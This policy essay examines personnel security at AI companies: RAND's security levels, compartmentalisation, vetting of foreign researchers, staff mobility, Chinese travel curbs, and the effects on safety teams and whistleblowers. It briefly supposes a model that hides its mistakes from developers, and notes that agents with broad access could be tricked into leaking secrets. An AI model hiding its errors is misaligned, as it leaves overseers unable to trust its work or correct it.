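AI systems can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. Separating teams does little to protect secrets if every team uses the same assistant, so the company also has to limit the assistant to what each user is allowed to see.

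### The five levels, as a researcher would experience them

Each of the five levels for insights matches a type of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
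| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but more access) |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret recipe for training models cheaply works with different kinds of data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

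At level 1, Chen logs in with a second form of identification and uses a company chat system that keeps records. Like every other employee, she can still open the other team's files and read the entire recipe. Her working day is much like one at any well-run technology company.

Level 2 adds informal need to know. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The team head sends a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. Chen also attends security training and needs approval for new browser extensions. The company must give staff a way to report security concerns without fear of reprisal. These measures are a small burden, although they depend on managers' judgment about who needs what.

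At level 3, the teams become formal compartments with code names, and Chen signs a separate nondisclosure agreement for hers. Someone in the other compartment writes a version of the answer without the sensitive details. It reaches her through a channel that logs the transfer. The channel also sends an alert, because nobody has passed information between those two teams before.

At Level 3, the company also starts to monitor Chen's behavior closely. Software flags departures from her normal pattern of work, such as a sudden rise in the number of files she opens. She can't use a personal laptop or a USB drive for research, and the company limits copying and screenshots. Security staff occasionally inspect her desk, and new colleagues in sensitive jobs go through background screening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to start noticing the constraints at this level but think a normal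 company could still tolerate them.

At level 4, the rules extend to Chen's private life. She must get approval for foreign travel, and if she handles the most sensitive work, she must tell the company about any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or let someone coerce her. Cleared government staff follow similar rules, but Chen reports to her employer. A monitoring team combines building-entry records with information about her travel, meetings and messages. The company reviews her papers and may review her social media posts, and guards can search her bag when she leaves a secure area.

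Chen's question about the recipe now needs approval from two people. The answer carries a hidden marker that identifies her copy, and the computer system tracks any document she bases on it. She can work remotely only from a few approved offices, and she can't use an outside company's cloud-based coding assistant on sensitive work.

The company may also give different people slightly altered versions of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest doing this even with training recipes and settings. This could catch a leaker, but an honest researcher might waste days on an altered setting unless the company made sure the changes were harmless.

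By level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two people on the other side write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a controlled storage device. If the answer raises another question, she has to start again. The study doesn't estimate the delay, but if each exchange took three working days, five rounds would take 15, compared with perhaps an afternoon if the two researchers could talk.

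Chen could not belong to both top compartments at once, and might have to wait before moving from one to the other. She could do and discuss her work on sensitive insights only inside secure buildings. The most sensitive insights would be open only to people with a security clearance or something equivalent, which would exclude most foreign staff. The company could forbid some trips. It might also require her to live at or next to the site, as Soviet weapons scientists did at Arzamas-16.

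A company could not do all of this alone, because only a government can grant clearances. Secure buildings and vetting systems can take years to set up, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need level 4 or 5 to start planning early. That makes sense for buildings, which nobody has to use until the threat justifies them, but rules about relationships and travel affect staff as soon as they take effect.

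### What the levels can and cannot protect

Compartments are central to RAND's approach, and the history of insiders mostly supports that choice, since limiting access has worked better than trying to identify disloyal people. But compartments protect a whole collection of secrets better than they protect any single secret. Suppose a foreign service has a 30 percent chance of recruiting someone in any group it targets. If one group knows everything, that is also the service's chance of getting everything. If the company has three compartments and the service tries all three, its chance of getting everything falls to about 3 percent (0.3³), but its chance of getting at least one compartment's secrets rises to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³).

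The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that the service has the resources for all of them. Monitoring would also make repeated attempts riskier. Still, the calculation shows why compartments protect a complicated training system, which a thief needs in full, better than a single idea that is useful by itself.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rate any company, and the reported measures do not all fit one level. OpenAI's fingerprint scanners and isolated computers resemble level 4 measures. A shared repository that shows engineers the details of unrelated projects would not meet the need-to-know requirement at level 2, if those projects are sensitive. Each level also requires the measures of the levels below it, so a company with some level 4 measures could still be vulnerable to a fairly ordinary thief.

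A company can also protect different assets at different levels, such as its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to try to steal the weights. The heaviest restrictions would then apply to a few servers and the people who run them, and most researchers could work much as they do now.

### Who decided what the levels should contain

The levels rest mainly on expert judgment. RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for each type of attacker and which protections would work. The research team compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that seemed too weak or too strong. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, reviewed the literature and asked for comments on a draft.

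Most participants were security specialists. RAND lists four in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in recruiting and manipulating people for intelligence, and three in hardware security, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was better placed to judge how a spy might steal a training recipe than how much the security levels would slow a research team, and nobody tested the levels on a working team.

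The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, the danger from insiders, and the need for compartments, but they disagreed about expensive physical protection. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Each group may have been generalizing from the attackers it knew best.

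They disagreed most sharply over measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would do great harm, but they could not agree on whether the protection was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each organization, because it depends on how valuable a particular insight is and who is trying to steal it.

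## Would the same costs appear at AI companies?

AI companies would probably lose more researchers to heavy personnel security than the weapons laboratories do, because much of the companies' staff comes from abroad and people who dislike the rules can join a rival within days. The effects on research speed and errors are harder to predict. The companies tightened their rules too recently for anyone to have measured the results, so most conclusions are inferences from older programs, and some are conjecture.

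### Where AI researchers come from

The weapons laboratories have for decades reserved their secret work for citizens and recruited accordingly, but AI companies grew without such a rule. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study in which graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US organizations in 2022. The leading companies don't publish their own figures, but when Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 of the new recruits it named had come from abroad, seven of them from China.

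These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because many of the researchers have become citizens and the 70 percent includes Americans who studied abroad. But even a rule that excluded only a quarter of a company's researchers would keep those people from its central work, whereas the foreign staff at Los Alamos in 1999 did only unclassified research. The evidence that AI companies are more vulnerable to such a rule comes from the industry itself, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people they would lose.

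*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions six years later. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States in 2025 for every one who had made the opposite journey.

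The number of scientists leaving the US for China is small but may be growing. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025), at least 85 scientists in all fields left US posts for full-time jobs at Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and November 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Researchers seem willing to tolerate considerable political suspicion in return for good colleagues, high pay and powerful computers. It is unknown whether they would also tolerate questions about their parents' contacts.

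### Departures over China policy

The clearest case of someone leaving an AI company over its position on China is Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in September 2025. Yao wrote on a personal website that strong disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China was about 40 percent of the reason for leaving. Yao said Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation", a description Yao thought most people at the company would also disagree with. The other reasons were mostly internal matters that Yao did not describe.

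Yao objected to public statements and did not mention vetting or monitoring. The case suggests that a company can lose staff because of how it talks about a threat, before it changes any rules. That fits the boycott of the weapons laboratories in 2000, but Yao's case is one person's account of a decision with several causes.

A much larger test came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Export law does not count green card holders as foreign persons, so the order covered fewer people than a citizenship rule would have. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality and suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

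Weapons laboratories have not had quite this problem, because their scientists don't use the weapons they design to do their daily work. An AI researcher who cannot use the company's best model may be unable to do much. Nobody seems to have published figures on resignations or refused job offers after the order, and 18 days may have been too short to cause many. But Khawam and Schnabel cite reporting by The Information that the order revived fears of a crackdown across the industry, and that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models.

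### Vetting people according to their access

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to keep hiring foreign researchers and to vet each one according to the harm that person could do. Their model is the technology control plan, a written set of rules about who may see what. It covers buildings, computers, training and vetting. Defense contractors and chip companies have used these plans for decades. They need them because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States.

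| What the employee can reach | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Nothing especially sensitive (most staff) | Immigration status and government screening lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or hacking abilities | Review of foreign travel, business ties and continuing contacts |
| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from security clearances, and continuing checks |

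Most employees would barely notice this system, which is its main attraction. It also resembles the Hamre Commission's advice to guard the few areas that hold secrets and leave the rest of the laboratory alone.

Some researchers would still face serious restrictions. A company may need a government license before showing controlled technology to a Chinese employee, and it must keep the employee away from that work while the application is pending. The government's policy is to refuse such licenses for Chinese nationals when the technology is military. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect that companies may have to keep some employees from doing work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, but not from working with models in general.

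California law is another obstacle. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character and background, it must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would not want a candidate to read a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Under a presidential memorandum from June 2026, agencies may already offer AI companies help with personnel vetting.

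That would solve the company's problem by taking away the researcher's chance to correct a mistake. Legal reviews of the Defense Department's proposed clearance denials have found such mistakes. A contractor's employee facing denial gets a statement of reasons and can contest it, but an AI researcher whom a company quietly keeps off a project because of a government recommendation might never learn why.

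The middle tier could also become a test of ancestry. Khawam and Schnabel want contacts and conduct to decide each case, and they point to a military export rule under which nationality alone does not bar access. But screening under the same rule covers regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens, and an employee with substantive contacts there is presumed to be a risk. Most Chinese researchers have parents in China and visit them. If ordinary family ties count, the vetting will flag many of the people it is supposed to keep, and they will probably see it as the Asian American scientists saw Los Alamos in 1999. This is an inference from the weapons laboratories, since no AI company has published results from such a scheme.

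### The case for stricter limits

Supporters of stricter limits doubt that vetting can identify dangerous people. A researcher may be loyal when hired but come under pressure two years later, when officials in their home country visit their relatives. A rule based on nationality at least doesn't require anyone to predict this. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee has held a hearing on the risks from foreign nationals at the Energy Department's laboratories, and Congress has barred citizens of four countries from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories. Some AI research could soon matter as much to national security as warhead design, so protecting it less may seem odd.

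Supporters of citizenship rules can also point to Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets. Barring Chinese citizens from that work would have prevented the best-documented theft from an AI company. But so many people in the industry are foreign-born that many thieves would be too, even if nationality had nothing to do with theft. A citizenship rule would have kept Klaus Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project, but not the American spies who worked there.

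A nationality rule imposed now would also do harm by pushing out foreign researchers who already know how the leading models work. Some would take that knowledge to China, as Qian Xuesen did after the United States revoked his clearance. A rule phased in gradually and applied only to new hires in a few posts would avoid most of this harm. For the great majority of AI jobs, vetting people according to what they can access looks like the better policy. The case for barring some people from handling raw model weights is stronger, because few employees need to handle them.

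### How easily researchers can leave

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind most modern language models, announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work at DeepMind, said he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. A bomb designer at Los Alamos in the 1950s could have moved to Livermore, but the same government owned the secrets and set the rules at both labs.

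Companies can do little to stop employees from joining competitors. California does not enforce noncompete clauses against employees. Fortune (2025) reported that London-based DeepMind holds some researchers to noncompete clauses lasting six to 12 months. These clauses delay the loss of know-how, but they might also deter candidates who don't want to spend up to a year out of a fast-moving field.

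Researchers sometimes mention openness when they explain why they changed jobs. In *Career Update*, an account of leaving DeepMind for Anthropic, Carlini (2025) describes Google Brain in 2018 as by far the best place to do research "in an open environment", but adds that much had changed since then, most importantly Brain's merger into DeepMind. This is weak evidence about personnel security, and Anthropic has plenty of secrets too, but it suggests that people notice when a research group becomes less open and that some of them can find work elsewhere.

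Company stock gives employees some reason to stay. Anthropic employees must work there for six months before their stock vests and becomes theirs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a researcher, Coxon, gave up that stock by leaving after four months to speak publicly about safety, though he still had shares in his previous employer, OpenAI. Most people would probably have waited for the stock to vest. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, employees who can sell their shares will find it easier to leave over a rule they dislike. This is conjecture, but it suggests that companies should be careful about introducing heavy restrictions just after listing.

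The mobility of AI researchers is well documented, but the claim that they would leave to escape security rules is mostly an inference from the weapons laboratories, where computer scientists had the best outside offers and seem to have left most readily.

### Would common rules keep people from leaving?

If every leading company had the same rules, researchers could not avoid them by moving to another leading company. Suppose 10 percent of a company's researchers dislike a new rule enough to leave for an equally good job without it. If the company adopts the rule alone, it could lose all of them. If its competitors adopt it too, those researchers can avoid it only by going to a university, a small start-up or another country, and perhaps a fifth of them would. The company would then lose 2 percent of its researchers instead of 10. These numbers are invented, but it is fairly clear that shared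 rules would reduce the loss.

Governments have often imposed common rules for this kind of reason. RAND reviewed how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, and found that regulators and industry groups acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. AI companies may also want the government to set the standard so that they can tell staff that everyone has to follow it. In the Falk and Kosfeld experiments, people gave more when someone other than their boss had imposed the restriction.

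AI companies could not simply copy the national laboratories' old agreements not to recruit one another's senior staff. In 2010 the Justice Department forced Google, Apple and several other technology companies to end similar agreements, which it said violated antitrust law.

Common rules would also make mistakes more harmful. A company that monitors its staff too heavily has a reason to stop when its competitors benefit, but if the whole industry does it, nobody can tell whether people would have worked better without it. A researcher who fails one company's vetting could also become unemployable at all of them, much as losing a clearance can end a career in defense. A modest common minimum with an appeals process would avoid the worst of these problems and still reduce the competitive disadvantage for companies that take security seriously.

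### China's travel limits

China has gone further than the United States in making rules that researchers cannot escape by changing jobs. In 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their foreign trips. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than for seniority alone.

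New Chinese border rules took effect on September 15. Citizens who endanger China's industrial or technological security by breaking technology export rules may be barred from leaving the country. According to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), people who return after committing crimes abroad that harm national security can be banned from traveling for six months to three years. ABC News reported that China's internet regulator said ordinary travelers had nothing to worry about.

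Later that month, the restrictions began to cover some researchers' and executives' families. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese report based on Bloomberg's. It is unclear how many families this covers, and the government has not banned all travel. Officials reportedly plan to add more people to the list.

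Americans with clearances agreed to travel rules when they took the job, but China is applying these rules to people who joined private companies under other terms. Bloomberg warned that this could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers might leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. That seems likely, because the rule gives a talented 25-year-old a reason to go abroad right away.

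There is no clear sign of this effect yet. China has trouble attracting foreign AI researchers even with a new visa and generous grants, but it had trouble before 2026 too, and language and pay could explain much of it. If young engineers do start leaving earlier, the figures probably won't show it for several years. Meanwhile, the rules may well keep some senior people in the country, so a simple count of departures could make the rules look successful.

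The limits could also stop useful knowledge from reaching China. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at a Singapore institute, on what is lost when people cannot travel: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Tacit knowledge is what people learn by working together and find hard to write down. A researcher who can't attend a conference abroad reveals less but also learns less. China may lose more knowledge this way than it protects, since it is still trying to catch up in some areas. This is conjecture, and would be less plausible if Chinese companies took the lead.

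### Speed against the risk of theft

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote in a post that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. Reuters quoted the post in a story carried by AsiaOne, and added that more security could also complicate the companies' plans to go public. DePue was describing what leaders believe, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

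A rough calculation shows when the trade would be worthwhile for a country trying to stay ahead. Suppose security measures slow research by a share *s* for a year, which costs 12*s* months of progress. Suppose they also reduce the chance of a serious theft by *d*, and such a theft would gain the rival country *g* months. The measures help the country keep its lead if

12*s* < *dg*.

If a theft would gain the rival six months, and the measures cut the chance of theft from 40 percent to 20 percent, they save 1.2 months on average. Over a year, they are worth having if they slow research by less than 10 percent. Nobody knows the real values, but logging file transfers surely slows research by less than that, while sending every technical question through a security officer could easily slow it by more.

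For OpenAI, unlike the country, slowing down by 10 percent means falling behind Google and Anthropic as well as China, and a theft by China would not put it further behind Google. OpenAI could therefore reasonably reject a security measure that would benefit the United States. This is the best argument for rules that apply to all the companies, and it explains DePue's observation without assuming that their leaders are reckless.

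War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues that a Chinese lead in artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks, could give Beijing a "strategic monopoly on global power", whether China gained that lead by its own efforts or through espionage or sabotage. If so, counting the months of lead lost understates the harm from a theft. It also understates the harm from slowing down, since a rival could then get there first without stealing anything. Higher stakes therefore make it more important to balance security against speed, but they don't by themselves favor more security.

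AI secrets also go out of date faster than most weapons secrets. The design of the W88 warhead has remained valuable for decades, while a training technique may be common knowledge within two years. Compartments can therefore help an AI company by delaying a leak for six months, but they would be disastrous if they delayed its own research by as long.

Judging from the Manhattan Project, compartments would probably slow the search for new methods more than they would slow a planned training run, where people have defined tasks. OpenAI has restricted access to much of its sensitive work since 2025, but nobody has published a comparison of its research speed before and after.

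### Safety teams, evaluators and whistleblowers

Compartments could especially hinder people whose job is to notice problems. Suppose a safety team finds that a new model hides its mistakes. To learn why, the team may need to know how another group rewarded the model during training, which may be one of the company's most valuable secrets. Without that information, the team may correct the behavior but miss its cause. Emilio Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge because he knew the physics and could see how the plant stored its uranium. No published case shows an AI company missing a serious flaw because of a compartment, so this too is an inference from older programs.

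A company could give a few safety researchers access to every compartment. That would copy the best feature of review by a rival laboratory, as long as the researchers didn't report to the managers whose work they were checking. But their broad access, like that of the NSA's system administrators, who could see far more than its analysts, would make them ideal targets for a foreign intelligence service. The company would have good reason to watch them closely, which might make them less willing to criticize. It would probably be best to monitor their file access strictly but let them write freely to the board and to approved outsiders.

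Outside evaluators are more exposed to these costs, because the company decides what they see. Government secrecy could add to the problem, since Executive Order 14409 provides for classified tests of AI models and for "trusted partners". According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the process lacks parties with the technical expertise to catch errors and has no established criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. The proposed solution is to have federally funded research centers act as independent assessors.

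That would help only if those centers can find the right people. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reports that the vast majority of American experts in AI security work outside the government, and that existing clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis. The nuclear weapons program had two large laboratories of cleared scientists who could check each other's work. If AI testing became classified next year, very few qualified people might be allowed to check the results. Clearing a pool of reviewers in advance would be an inexpensive way to reduce that risk.

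Whistleblowers also need to see a problem before they can report it. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would skip oversight steps. An employee inside one compartment could not judge whether that was happening elsewhere in the company. Managers could also dismiss a warning from someone who knew only part of the story, as a Pentagon official did with the A-12. In 2025 California passed a law protecting certain AI company employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it gives them no right to see more information.

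Whatever the facts of the case, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also have made other employees afraid to tell outside evaluators everything the rules allow. The only direct evidence of such fear at an AI company is the researchers' own letter.

### What AI agents change

AI agents now do a growing share of the companies' research, which could reduce how many people need to know a secret. Suppose 30 people know a training method and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one leaks it is about 26 percent. If agents can do enough of the work that only 10 people need to know the method, the chance falls to about 10 percent. With fewer people to vet, the company could also afford to vet them carefully and pay them well for the inconvenience.

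No older secret program could use AI agents in place of some of its staff. Doing so would leave fewer people to notice a mistake, and the agents would need access to the secrets. An agent has no relatives whom a foreign state can threaten, but an outsider might trick it, or an employee might simply ask it for information they shouldn't have. Companies could end up with ten trusted researchers and thousands of agents that can read everything. No one yet knows whether agents make secrets safer overall.

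There is better evidence that AI tools can help an insider. AsiaOne reports that, according to prosecutors, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has pleaded not guilty. Such information may once have been safe because it was scattered across hundreds of files that nobody had time to read. Research notes are vulnerable in the same way, and OpenAI used to keep many of them on Slack and GitHub, where large numbers of employees could find them.

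Companies will want to record what employees ask their AI tools. Khawam and Schnabel recommend logging both the questions and the answers, because an internal model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains. This makes sense for security, but it is more intrusive than recording who opened a document, because researchers use these tools to try out half-formed ideas, including bad ones and criticisms of their own company. If they think managers read the logs, some will stop asking. Chinese factory workers hid their better methods from passing managers, which suggests that logging could harm research, though nobody has tested this on AI researchers. A company could limit the harm by opening the logs only when it has a specific reason.
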